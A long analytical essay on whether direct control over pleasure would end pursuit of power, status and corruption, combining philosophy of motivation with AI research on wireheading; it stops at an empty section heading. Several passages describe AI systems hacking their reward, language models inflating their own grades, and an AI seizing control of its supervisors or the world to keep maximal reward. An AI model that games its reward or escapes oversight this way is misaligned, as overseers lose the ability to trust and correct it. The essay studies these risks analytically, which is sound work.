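# Would Direct Control Over Pleasure End the Pursuit of Power, Status and Resources?

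## What is the claim, and what exactly would be switched off?

Hedonic control is the ability to set one's own pleasure, displeasure, fear or craving directly, without changing anything in the outside world. Drugs and brain electrodes already give people and laboratory animals crude versions of it. Some people argue that a human or artificial agent with full control would lose interest in power, status and wealth, because agents pursue those things for the feelings they bring. Corruption and coercion, they argue, would then disappear too. Critics reply that people want rank for its own sake, that they need power to get things done, or that contented agents would lose out to more driven ones. The dispute draws on the philosophy of motivation, neuroscience, the economics of rank, game theory and evolutionary biology.

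Suppose an official scores bids for a city's bridge repairs, and a contractor has offered her money for a favourable score. She is afraid of a rival in the next office who wants her post, and before she retires she would like to outrank the colleagues who joined the department in the same year as she did. Now suppose she can switch off the pull of the bribe, the fear and the wish to outrank her colleagues. She would still have to pay for her mother's nursing home, the rival would still want her post, and a promotion would still let her decide which bridges the city repairs. These facts complicate the simplest account, in which she scores the bids honestly and goes home. Whether she still has any reason to take the money or fight for the promotion depends on what she wanted them for and on exactly what she has switched off.

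### What the official stands to gain and lose

Power is the ability to control what others do or get. Status is the rank or respect that others grant a person. The official has power because her signature releases the city's money, but her status depends on whether the engineers down the corridor think she knows anything about bridges. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, trace power to control over valued resources and status to respect in the eyes of others. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, write that people defer to the powerful because they must and to the respected because they choose to. Someone can have one without the other, like the supervisor in their example who got the job through nepotism and whose subordinates do not respect him. Hedonic control would let the official give herself the feeling of being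 respected, but changing her own feelings would not make other people respect her.

Status is also a positional good, which means its value depends on having more of it than others, or ranking above them, so not everyone can have it. Money is only partly positional. Anderson and colleagues point out that wealth alone earns a rich person no deference from someone equally rich. But money still pays the nursing home, whatever the neighbours earn. When the official wants money for that bill, it is an instrumental goal, something she wants as a means to something else.

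Corruption is the use of an entrusted position for private gain, which is close to the definition in Transparency International's *What is corruption?*, "the abuse of entrusted power". The contractor's envelope clearly fits. Philosophers find the definition too narrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Corruption* gives the counterexample of police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice, corrupting their office but gaining nothing. An official who rigged a tender because she sincerely believed that the losing firm built unsafe bridges would also gain nothing, and turning off her appetite for money would not stop her. The same entry includes an academic who plagiarises purely to raise her standing among academics. She gains privately without receiving any money, so "gain" has to cover status as well as money.

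Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off. If the rival tells the official to approve a certain bid or lose her job, he is trying to coerce her. The contractor, who proposes to make her better off, is making an offer. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what one compares its outcome with. Kiener, in *Coercion*, sets out the philosopher Robert Nozick's two candidates: what would normally happen, and what morality requires. Suppose the contractor has paid the official every December for ten years and now says that the payments will stop unless she favours his bid. This is a threat compared with what normally happens, but only another offer compared with what morality requires, which is that she receive nothing. Nozick's rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes this a threat.

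The words "worse off" are also ambiguous, and the argument about hedonic control depends on that ambiguity. If being worse off means feeling worse, nobody can threaten a person who sets her own feelings. If it includes losing a job, a home or a life, others can still threaten her. Some coercion also bypasses motives altogether, so it would work even on a person in perfect bliss. Kiener separates the robber's threat, which works through the victim's choice, from physical coercion such as imprisonment, which works by force.

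### Three abilities under one name

People who discuss hedonic control often conflate three abilities: setting how good one feels, choosing what makes one feel good, and removing a desire altogether. An agent could have any of them without the others. All three come up in *Superintelligences' motivation*, the mailing-list post in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) coined "autopotent" for an agent with complete power over, and good knowledge of, its own workings. The official's case shows why they need separating, since each ability would affect her differently.

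In the first case, the official offered a bribe can set how good she feels. The extreme form is wireheading, which means getting reward by acting on the reward mechanism itself instead of doing what normally earns the reward. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for each pulse of current. If the official holds her pleasure at its maximum all day, the bribe cannot make her feel any better. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay in favour of abolishing suffering by biotechnology, rejects the lever-pressing rat as a model and proposes a milder form, which is to raise the hedonic set-point, the level of well-being around which a person's moods fluctuate. Moods would still rise and fall, but around a much higher level. An official with a raised set-point would feel wonderful on an ordinary day, but taking the bribe would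 still make her feel slightly better than refusing it, so she would still have some incentive to take it.

There may also be no single level of pleasure to set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), research on emotion suggests that pleasure may divide into several biological kinds that often influence one another. Neuroscientists separate wanting, which is being driven towards a reward, from liking, which is enjoying it. According to *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, the chemical messenger dopamine mediates wanting, while the brain's own opioids have more to do with liking. If that is right, the official could give herself an afternoon of enjoyment and still reach for the envelope.

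With the second ability instead, her overall mood stays where it was, but she can decide what pleases her. She might attach pleasure to scoring bids accurately and make the bribe feel like nothing. Bostrom had something like this in mind when he asked why an agent able to "associate pleasure with any activity whatsoever" would not pick an activity that was also useful. But the ability doesn't determine what she chooses to enjoy. She could just as well attach pleasure to beating her colleagues if she thought enjoying the contest would help her win it, and she would then compete harder than she does today. Similarly, an ambitious person who dislikes office politics could use the ability to start enjoying it.

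What she would pick depends on her second-order desires, which are her desires about which desires to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the term in 1971, and teaching notes from Pomona College lay out his main example, an addict who craves a drug and wishes that he did not. This addict needs the ability to remove a desire altogether. Feeling better in general might not help him, and he does not want a new source of pleasure. If the official is ashamed of her wish to outrank her old colleagues, she can delete it, and it will stop motivating her even if her mood does not improve. If she is proud of it, she will keep it. Frankfurt also pointed out that a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor, for example, might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but never want it to move him to act. Similarly, the official might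 keep her ambition because it feels pleasant, while making sure that it never affects a bid.

Bostrom concluded from this that once people can easily modify what they want, their second-order desires (what they want to want) will determine their first-order ones. He wrote that anyone trying to predict the future should therefore study the second-order desires of the most powerful agents. The technology alone would determine little about how the official behaves. Two officials with the same switch could become a saint and a tyrant if they wanted to have different desires.

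Deleting a desire also has a limit, because it leaves the official's other reasons in place. If she wanted the promotion partly to outrank people and partly to get the bridges repaired, deleting the desire to outrank people still leaves her wanting it for the bridges. Deleting her fear of the rival has a similar limit. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* describes fear, anger and the other unpleasant emotions as carriers of information that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Without the fear, she loses a warning, but the rival is still there, and she can reason her way to the same precautions if she still cares about keeping the post.

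### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the case for the claim comes out as follows.

1. Agents seek power, status and resources for the feelings these bring.
2. Hedonic control supplies the same feelings more cheaply.
3. Agents drop a costly means to an end once they have a cheaper one.
4. Corruption and coercion arise from the pursuit of power, status and resources.

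Therefore agents with hedonic control would stop pursuing power, status and resources, and corruption and coercion would stop too.

The premise about why agents seek power applies psychological hedonism, the view that people pursue only pleasure and the avoidance of pain for their own sake. Jeremy Bentham stated this view most famously in 1789, when he wrote that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* gives the version that hedonists find easiest to hold, which is that every basic desire is for pleasure. A desire is basic if a person has it regardless of what else she thinks its object will bring. The official's desire for promotion is then non-basic, since she has it only because she thinks promotion will somehow bring her pleasure.

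The argument needs something close to psychological hedonism about all basic desires, not just the desire for power, at least for agents whose other aims cost money or require the cooperation of others. Any basic desire for something outside oneself can give a person a use for resources, and often for power as well. Suppose an official seeks power only for the pleasure of it but loves her mother for her mother's sake. However much pleasure she can give herself, she still needs money for her mother's nursing home. A weaker doctrine, that pleasure and pain often or always have some influence on behaviour, is uncontroversial according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that hedonic control would remove one influence among several.

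Whether a switch can supply "the same feelings" depends on what pleasure is. Some theories treat pleasure as a way of feeling, which a good enough device could produce on demand. Others treat it as an attitude towards something. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that to take pleasure in a fact is to desire that it be so while believing that it is so. On his account, the official would have to make herself believe that people respect her to give herself the pleasure of being respected. If they do not, the substitute requires a delusion, and she may not count it as the same thing. She may also not count it as the same if she cares how her pleasures come about. In *Re: Superintelligences' motivation*, a follow-up to his post, Bostrom (1997) distinguished wanting pleasure from wanting pleasure that stems from a virtuous act.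 Someone with the latter goal still wants an inner state, but she cannot reach it by turning a dial, because that would produce the pleasure without the act.

The claim that people would stop pursuing power, status and resources if they had an easier way to get pleasure assumes that they compare ways of getting a feeling and choose the easiest. That assumption fits someone motivated by the prospect of enjoyment better than someone who keeps wanting things without liking them, because the second person isn't choosing between ways to get a feeling.

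The premise that corruption grows out of the pursuit of power, status and resources fits the official better than the contractor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tenders in which every competing firm pays bribes and the officials in charge ignore any firm that does not. Firms that would rather not bribe do it anyway. The contractor may take no pleasure in bribing and have no craving for riches; he wants to keep his firm alive, and he has to pay to compete. One could call that the pursuit of resources and so keep the premise, but his motive would still be very different from the feelings that the argument began with.

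Three groups of critics reject the conclusion, each disputing a different part of the argument. One group thinks people want rank for itself, and so denies the premise that agents seek it for the feelings it brings. In 1729 Joseph Butler counted the desire for esteem among the passions that aim at something other than pleasure, and David Hume added the desires for fame and power. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth report evidence that people want more respect than others get, which is different from wanting a private feeling.

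Those who think power is a means to other ends also deny this premise, but for a different reason. If an agent wants a bridge built or a physics problem solved, feeling good does not help it achieve that.

Those who think contented agents would be outcompeted can accept all four premises about any single agent and still deny that agents who give up the pursuit of power, status and resources will be around later. According to *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, naturally happy and unanxious creatures on the African savannah "typically got outbred or eaten or both".

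## Why might hedonic control remove the drive?

The claim is easiest to defend for an agent that wants only pleasure and can produce as much of it as it likes. One example is the autopotent agent in Bostrom's January 1997 post, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that can rewire itself with a robot arm or rewrite its own program.

### An agent that works for pleasure

Suppose the makers of this system motivate it with pleasure and pain. They give it a hard physics problem, and it works on the problem because it expects pleasure when it succeeds. Pleasure is its ultimate goal, and the solution is only a means to it. But the system knows which internal state constitutes the reward, and it can put itself into that state without doing any physics. It could copy the exact state it would have been in after solving the problem, or it could make the pleasure as intense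 as possible and keep it going indefinitely, which is more than its makers had offered. Bostrom concluded that the system would take this direct route and would not "care one bit about the physics problem", or about any other problem.

The argument also applies to winning an election, making a fortune or gaining a seat on the board. If the bridge official wants promotion only for the pleasure it brings, and she can produce that pleasure at will, she would gain nothing from years of office politics. Copying the whole mental state addresses the worry that the substitute would be a different feeling. If enjoying respect requires believing that people respect her, she can give herself that belief too. The belief may be false, but that would matter to her only if she wanted something besides pleasure.

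Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist", meaning someone who pursues only her own pleasure. He was making a point about design, that anyone who wants useful work from such a system has to motivate it in some other way. His conclusion also provides a test for hedonism. If an agent has full hedonic control, doesn't fear losing it and still keeps seeking office, it must want something besides pleasure. How many people are hedonists by this test is a question for psychology.

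Bostrom (1997) repeated the argument in *Predictions from Philosophy?* but added that the system must be convinced that its human supervisors would not interfere. A system that expects them to cut off its pleasure has a reason to get control of them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a system takes over the world so it can set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its life.

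### Goals that the switch cannot reach

The argument fails for an agent whose ultimate goal is something outside itself, as Bostrom pointed out in the same post. If the system's goal is a solution to the physics problem, it has no reason to give itself pleasure or a false belief that it has found one, because neither would solve the problem. It judges a change to itself by its current goal, not the one it would have afterwards. The same is true of the official if she wants the promotion for the sake of the bridges.

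A week later Bostrom sorted goals more finely, by whether they concern something inside or outside the agent and whether it matters how it came about. The official's wish for respect could take any of the four resulting forms. She might want to feel respected, or to feel respected because she has earned it. She might want her colleagues to respect her, whatever she feels, or to respect her for her work and not because of a flattering rumour. The switch fully satisfies only the wish to feel respected.

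Even an agent with purely inner goals might leave the switch alone. Robin Hanson, an economist who replied to Bostrom's post, suggested that a system could want to do what its makers ask and also want to go on wanting it. Bostrom agreed and admitted that he had been wrong to call such a value external. In his essay, Bostrom phrased it as a rule, "don't rewire your own motivation centre!" An agent that follows this rule can still work for pleasure, but it has to get that pleasure by succeeding. Some ambitious people would probably adopt the rule. For example, a politician who thinks her hunger for office is the best thing about her would not switch it off.

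Whether someone adopts such a rule depends on her second-order desires. Bostrom expected these to determine first-order desires once technology made first-order desires easy to change. He also thought that direct control over motivation, by drugs or implanted electrodes, might be one of the forces that make advanced civilisations end up alike wherever they started. If nearly everyone would prefer to be rid of greed and fear, a whole species could end up without them, which is roughly what supporters of the claim hope for. But the same essay contains a scenario, "somewhat ludicrous" in Bostrom's words, in which one of two zealous religions takes hold in every civilisation. Its followers use drugs and electrodes to secure their strongholds and win converts until they dominate the planet. In this scenario control over motivation is a means to power, because the believers control other people's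 motivation as well as their own.

In July 1997 Bostrom specified that the higher-order desires that would count are those of the influential people in the society that develops the first superintelligence. This counts against the claim, since influential people may well have gained their influence by wanting it, and may be glad that they want it.

Bostrom did not expect autopotent agents to be idle, and he distrusted the popular idea that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual and spiritual pursuits with no thought of practical advantage. His examples of practical concerns included personal safety, influence and more computing resources. The claim expects an autopotent agent to give up much the same things. The two views are compatible because a pure hedonist would turn its pleasure to maximum and need no activity at all, but an agent with even a mild interest in the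 outside world would still have a use for influence and resources.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach summed up the case for the claim in a tweet that *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes as tongue-in-cheek. He wrote that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". A reward function is the rule that turns what an agent does into a score. The theorem's name comes from *The Big Lebowski*, a film whose hero is a contented layabout. Bach was arguing against Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI with the goal of amassing paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would foresee how much work that is and hack its reward function instead. Stanisław Lem had the idea earlier, in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. His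 clever machines follow a law of least resistance, by which they perform a task only if that is easier than getting out of it.

The "theorem" amounts to a comparison of costs. Suppose that doing the task brings a reward R_task at a cost c_task, and that hacking brings R_hack at a cost c_hack. An agent that cares only about reward minus cost will hack whenever

R_hack − c_hack > R_task − c_task.

If the hack brings at least as much reward as the task, it is more attractive whenever it takes less effort. Winning high office can take thirty years of meetings, favours and fundraising, so an effortless switch that brought as much pleasure would be far more attractive.

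In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) proved a version of this for agents that act over many steps. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a wireheading action is always available and always gives a reward of 1, and that honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is also less than 1. Wireheading forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Working for one step and wireheading from then on is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so even one step of work lowers the total reward. If r is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, wireheading throughout is worth 10, and working for one step first is worth at most 9.6.

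But the proof depends on its assumptions, one of which is that the agent must either wirehead or work at every step. A politician who can press a switch at breakfast and campaign for the rest of the day doesn't face that choice. If campaigning still brings her anything she values that the switch doesn't, she will do both.

One common reply to Bach is Bostrom's exception. An AI that wants paperclips can work out that setting its paperclip counter to the maximum would not produce any more of them. Only an AI that wants a high reading on the counter has a reason to tamper with it. Bach assumes that the AI wants the reading, just as anyone who makes the claim about power assumes that people want the feeling.

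Another reply is that people already break the rule, since many set themselves tasks far harder than getting hold of strong drugs, the nearest thing to a hack that most people have. Bach's defenders can answer that drugs are a bad hack because they wear off and wreck the user's health, and that a perfect switch would do neither. That defence seems fair to me, but it also means that people's behaviour today is poor evidence either for or against the theorem.

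### Pleasure without rationing

Hedonic control might also reduce conflict between people who want the same thing. David Pearce, a philosopher who argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, points out that people don't have to ration the physical processes that produce well-being, as they do positional goods. Only one official can head a department, but any number of officials can feel the pleasure of heading it without leaving less for the others. If they were competing for that feeling, they would no longer have a reason to compete.

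Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines technology so advanced that people can immediately have almost anything they want. Positional goods remain an exception, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), because a machine might turn a mountain into candy but can't make everyone come first in a contest. Hedonic control could give everyone the feeling of coming first, which would be enough if people compete for that feeling, but not if they want to actually be first.

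### Satisfying some wants and not others

A weaker version of the claim doesn't require bliss or even full control. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that AI developers find out which of a system's unintended wants are easy to grant, such as a high score for its work, and grant them as long as they don't catch it misbehaving. The proposal is modelled on how societies deal with hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing so.

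In the proposal's rough calculation, the developers guarantee the system a reward that it values as much as a 99% chance of the best cheap thing they could give it. Seizing control to get that thing then makes sense only if the chance of success is greater than 0.99 times the system's confidence that the developers will keep providing the reward. If the system is 90% confident, it needs better than an 89% chance of success. A system that expected nothing from cooperating would accept much worse odds.

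This only works on wants that the reward can satisfy. If an AI system's motives are 90% easily satisfied wants and 10% ambition, then once its developers have satisfied those wants, ambition drives nearly everything else it does, although it could still lose the reward. Redwood Research compares this to feeding people who hate their government, which gives them time and energy to organise a rebellion. A single insatiable want makes the whole set insatiable, according to *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*. Similarly, hedonic control might rid an official of her fears and her taste for luxury, leaving her free to concentrate on becoming mayor.

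### A button that resets an agent's needs

Experimenters have no autopotent agent to study, so Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave a switch to simple programs that learn by reinforcement, meaning trial and error with a numerical reward. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The reward is almost 1 for reaching the goal quickly and 0.1 for reaching it at the last moment.

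The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little with every step, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. Metoyer adds the squares of the needs to get the agent's total drive,

D = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²,

and at each step pays the agent the amount by which its drive has fallen:

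r_t = D_t − D_(t+1).

If the drive rises, the reward is negative. In some runs the agent also had a button that set all three needs to zero. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so pressing the button on the first step gives a reward of 0.75.

The agent learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it, from the same random starting points. In a second task, where the agent had to get past a locked door to pick up a ball, it succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. This looks like a small-scale version of Bostrom's physics problem, with agents that stop working because they can satisfy themselves.

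But the rewards gave them no reason to stop. Each drive-based reward is the earlier level of drive minus the later one, so over a whole episode these rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.40, up to 0.55 and then down to 0, the rewards are 0.35, −0.15 and 0.55, and the total is 0.75. An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore get at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer then calculated the total reward an agent could get by pressing the button at the start, taking the shortest path to the goal, and perhaps pressing again just before reaching it. The total was at least 1.462 on all 200 layouts that he checked.

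The best policy therefore uses the button once or twice and still solves the task. The agents that failed earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned. They failed because they hadn't learned the best policy, not because of their incentives.

The agents pressed the button on between 6% and 27% of steps, not constantly like the rat at its lever. An agent choosing at random among the seven available actions would press it on 14%. They mostly wandered, picking up the key in the great majority of episodes, opening the door in about one in six, and usually coming close to running out of time. Nearly all of them had found the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 that found it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before failing. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that random behaviour includes enough button presses to keep the needs low.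 The agent would then collect nearly all the available relief without learning anything, and these frequent rewards would drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Penalizing button presses changed the result. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs solved the task. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did, although 7 of them still pressed the button at least once per episode on average. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would succeed at the larger penalty. A small penalty could be enough because the button was worth little. On a simplified grid, an ideal agent gained only about 0.012 from having it. The needs themselves did not hurt performance. In the same setting, all 20 runs succeeded with needs and no button, compared with 11 of 20 when the agent had no needs and worked only for the goal.

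The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the claim. Bostrom's agent understands its own architecture and gives up physics because it has nothing more to gain from it. Metoyer's agents could see only a small patch of the grid, and the reward for reaching the goal was still available, but the button could not provide it. The results do suggest that a switch could weaken ambition in another way, because an agent that can relieve its needs from the start may never learn that harder things are worth doing. Nobody knows whether that would happen to children who grew up with hedonic control.

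### Language models that grade themselves

In Africa and Ting's experiment, by contrast, the switch controlled all the reward the agent could get. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, an outside score set the reward. In another, the models also graded their own answers, but the grades didn't affect the reward. In the most important condition, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward.

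Llama's summaries show the effect most clearly. When its own grades set the reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, both were about 0.20. Part of the gap is ordinary overconfidence, since models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades did not affect the reward. When the grades did affect it, the figure rose to about 0.92, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. For film reviews, where right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart, the inflation was only about 0.20.

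Mistral kept getting about three-quarters of its sums right while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition, a wrong sum with a grade of 1 earned the same reward as a right one. A simpler explanation is that controlling its own reward removed Mistral's incentive to be accurate but gave it no incentive to be inaccurate, so training didn't push it to lose the arithmetic it already had. An official with perfect control over her own pleasure might likewise have nothing left to gain from promotion but keep pursuing it out of habit.

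## Do people pursue power for the pleasure of it?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists, economists and philosophers widely accepted in the nineteenth century that people pursue everything, including power, for the sake of pleasure, but widely rejected this view in the twentieth. The argument for hedonic control depends on something close to the nineteenth-century view.

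### Expected pleasure and present pleasure

Suppose the bridge official wants to head her department. Psychological hedonists can explain this in two ways that are easy to confuse. She may want the job because she expects to enjoy having it. Or the thought of having it may please her now, and her wanting the job may consist in that pleasure. The philosopher Justin Gosling argued in 1969 that hedonism stays attractive largely because people switch between conflicting readings like these.

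Direct control over pleasure would affect the two kinds of wanting differently. If the official wants the promotion for the enjoyment it would bring, she can produce that enjoyment directly and no longer needs the promotion. If the thought of promotion pleases her now, raising her general mood won't make it any less pleasing. To stop wanting the promotion, she would have to make that particular thought stop pleasing her, and she would need a reason to do that.

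Present pleasure also explains some pursuits that expected pleasure cannot. For example, people work to be famous after death, though nobody expects to enjoy it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes explained this in *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, by saying that they have "a present delight therein, from the foresight of it".

A hedonist who can appeal to any pleasure, at any time, can explain any choice. If a politician ruins her health and her marriage for an office that makes her miserable, the hedonist can say that she would have been more miserable without it, or that she enjoys it unconsciously. If the only evidence for this is that she chose the office, then "people pursue pleasure" is true by definition, and it doesn't help us predict whether she would give up the office for a switch that gave her pleasure directly.

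In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler uses "self-love" to mean the general desire for one's own happiness. He grants that all of a person's desires could be called self-love, since they are his own and satisfying them pleases him. But then, he objects, we would have no words for the difference between a man who coolly calculates his advantage and one who takes revenge knowing that it will ruin him. Similarly, an official who would accept the switch in place of promotion has a different motive from one who would not, even if a hedonist calls both motives by the same name.

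### Does the appetite come first?

Butler also argued that self-love cannot be the only motive. He thought that eating food pleases us more than swallowing a stone would only because we already have an appetite for food. Pleasure comes from getting what we want, so we must want something besides pleasure to have any. On this view of power, winning an election delights a candidate who wanted to win but does little for one who stood as a favour to her party. The pleasure of winning can't explain why the first candidate wanted to win, because she wouldn't have felt it if she hadn't already wanted to win.

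This is a good argument against the idea that ambition is just the pursuit of a pleasant sensation that power happens to cause, but it doesn't refute hedonism. Some pleasures need no earlier desire, such as the smell of a flower you walk past. Similarly, a clerk who never wanted authority might take charge of an office for a week and discover that she loves it. If she then applies for the post, she may well be doing it for the enjoyment.

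The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out another gap in Butler's argument in 1992. Even if a desire for food must come before the pleasure of eating, people may have that desire only because they want pleasure and believe that food will bring it. Butler showed that people desire external things, but not that they desire them for their own sake.

Past pleasure may also have created the desire for power. A girl whose parents praised her whenever she came top of the class may still want to come top at fifty, when her parents are dead and winning brings her little joy. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes the formation of all our desires. If he is right, pleasure explains where her ambition came from, but a pleasure switch she gets at fifty can't change how it formed. The switch would end her ambition only if the desire fades once the pleasure is available elsewhere,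 and brain research that separates wanting from liking gives some reason to doubt that it would.

Butler made an exception for money. A few people might want riches without any thought of using them, which he called madness, but he thought that ordinary covetous people want riches for the satisfaction they bring. On his account, hedonic control could cure much ordinary greed without affecting the love of honour. He also conceded that when we "sit down in a cool hour" we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we think that it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. An ambitious person with a switch might decide on such reflection that her ambition wasn't worth the trouble. But she might also find that it did her happiness no harm, since she could now control her happiness herself, and carry on.

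### Power as protection

Hobbes thought that all people have a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He thought they seek more power mainly because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have, and not always because they hope for a more intense delight or can't be content with a moderate amount. Even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad.

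Hedonic control would remove the anxiety but not the danger, just as the official would still have her rival. In *The Leviathan*, Hobbes extends the point to people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". He argues that because some conquerors enjoy contemplating their own power and pursue it further than their safety requires, these people must also expand to survive. Hedonic control might satisfy the conquerors, but their neighbours could relax only if they knew about it and believed it would last.

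Switching off fear could make matters worse. Hobbes listed fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, because it makes them willing to obey a common authority. Bertrand Russell took nearly the opposite view in his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), where he said that fear makes people hate what they fear and leads them into cruelty. Both could be right, since fear of punishment restrains people and fear of a neighbour provokes them. Deleting fear altogether would remove both effects.

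Hedonic control would work best where people are still afraid after the danger has passed. Russell took in two little girls from Estonia who had nearly starved in a famine. They had plenty to eat in his house, but spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. He thought that acquisitiveness, the wish to own as much as possible, grew out of such fear combined with the desire for necessities, and that John D. Rockefeller's fortune had a similar origin in childhood poverty. If so, hedonic control might have stopped the girls from stealing, because they no longer needed the potatoes. Hobbes's kings still face a real danger, because their neighbours have armies.

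### Power as comparison

Hobbes's third cause of conflict, after gain and safety, was glory. He thought people want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Jean-Jacques Rousseau made this desire central to his account of society in the *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). He distinguished *amour de soi*, a natural concern for one's own preservation, from *amour-propre*, a concern for how one compares with others, which he thought people acquire by living together. In *Emile* (1762) he added that *amour-propre* can never be satisfied, because it requires other people to prefer us to themselves.

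Hedonic control could remove the pain of being slighted, which might prevent many quarrels. It might also remove one motive for oppression. Rousseau wrote that the rich and powerful value what they have only because others lack it, and that they would stop being happy if the people stopped being miserable. Hedonic control could keep them happy while everyone else prospered, but this helps only if they want wealth and power for the happiness it brings. *Amour-propre*, the desire to be esteemed by others, concerns what other people actually think, so feeling respected would not satisfy it. A person would have to delete the desire itself. Rousseau thought people acquire it from society, which gives some hope that a person could live without it, but a proud person may not want to give it up.

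Russell distinguished between rivalry and vanity. As an example of rivalry he cited the sons of sultans, who fought civil wars that ruined everyone, and he claimed that many men will "cheerfully face impoverishment" if it completely ruins their rivals. This is hard to explain as a desire for comfort, but it could still be a desire for the pleasure of seeing a rival ruined. Economic experiments on rank can separate these motives better than historical examples can. Russell thought vanity grows the more it is satisfied, so famous people want ever more press cuttings. A private feeling of fame might satisfy some of them, or it might leave them wanting more, as the press cuttings do.

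Hobbes wrote that some vainglorious men enjoy thinking themselves gallant but never attempt anything, because they expect danger to expose them. These men are harmless and pleased with themselves, which is close to what supporters of hedonic control have in mind. But other vainglorious men, who judge their abilities by flattery or by one lucky success, rush into fights and then retreat when danger comes near. Giving people the feeling of power without any power could therefore make some of them idle and others reckless.

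Ease doesn't reliably keep people out of politics either. Hobbes thought that a desire for ease and sensual pleasure makes people readier to obey, which favours the claim that direct control over pleasure would end the pursuit of power. But elsewhere in *Leviathan* he wrote that man is "most troublesome when he is most at ease", because he then has leisure to show off his wisdom and to control those who govern.

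### Power for its own sake

In notes from 1888, published after his death in *The Will to Power*, Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that people do not strive for pleasure, but feel it when they achieve what they were striving for, as a symptom of having gained power. In *The Antichrist* he defined happiness as the feeling that power is growing and that one is overcoming a resistance. A switch could produce that feeling, but if Nietzsche was right, it would not give people the power they were striving for. They would also lose a useful way to tell whether their power was growing.

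Nietzsche interpreted kindness and even self-denial as ways of exercising power. His view has the same weakness as hedonism, because if every kind of striving counts as striving for power, nothing anyone does could show him to be wrong. His account is more useful as a reminder that people can take pleasure in every success without having pursued it for the pleasure.

Russell thought that love of power was by far the strongest motive in the lives of important men and that nothing short of omnipotence could satisfy it completely. He quoted the Prussian general Blücher, who saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and called him a fool "to have all this and to go running after Moscow". A simple hedonist would be puzzled in the same way. But palaces supply comfort, which feels different from conquest. Napoleon's career shows that luxury did not satisfy his ambition. It does not show whether the exact feeling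 of conquest, which hedonic control would provide, would have satisfied it.

Some of Russell's examples even favour the hedonist. He wrote that a petty official who handles building permits "will obviously get more pleasure from saying 'No'" than from saying yes, because power is shown by making people do what they would rather not. If she refuses permits for that pleasure, a switch would remove her reason for refusing them, which could benefit many applicants.

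Russell's example of a pure lover of power was Baron Holstein, who controlled the German Empire's foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. Holstein lived in a slum, refused invitations to court because he had no court dress, and blackmailed the chancellor. According to Russell, he used the blackmail to compel the adoption of the foreign policy he preferred, not to get money or fame. This makes him a doubtful example of loving power for itself, because he may have wanted power only as a means to that policy. He could have been after the thrill of wielding power in secret, the power itself, or the policy, and hedonic control could replace only the thrill.

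Removing the love of power would also have drawbacks. Russell believed that it is the main motive for pursuing knowledge, and that a reformer may love power as much as a despot does.

### Would a ruler accept the feeling of ruling?

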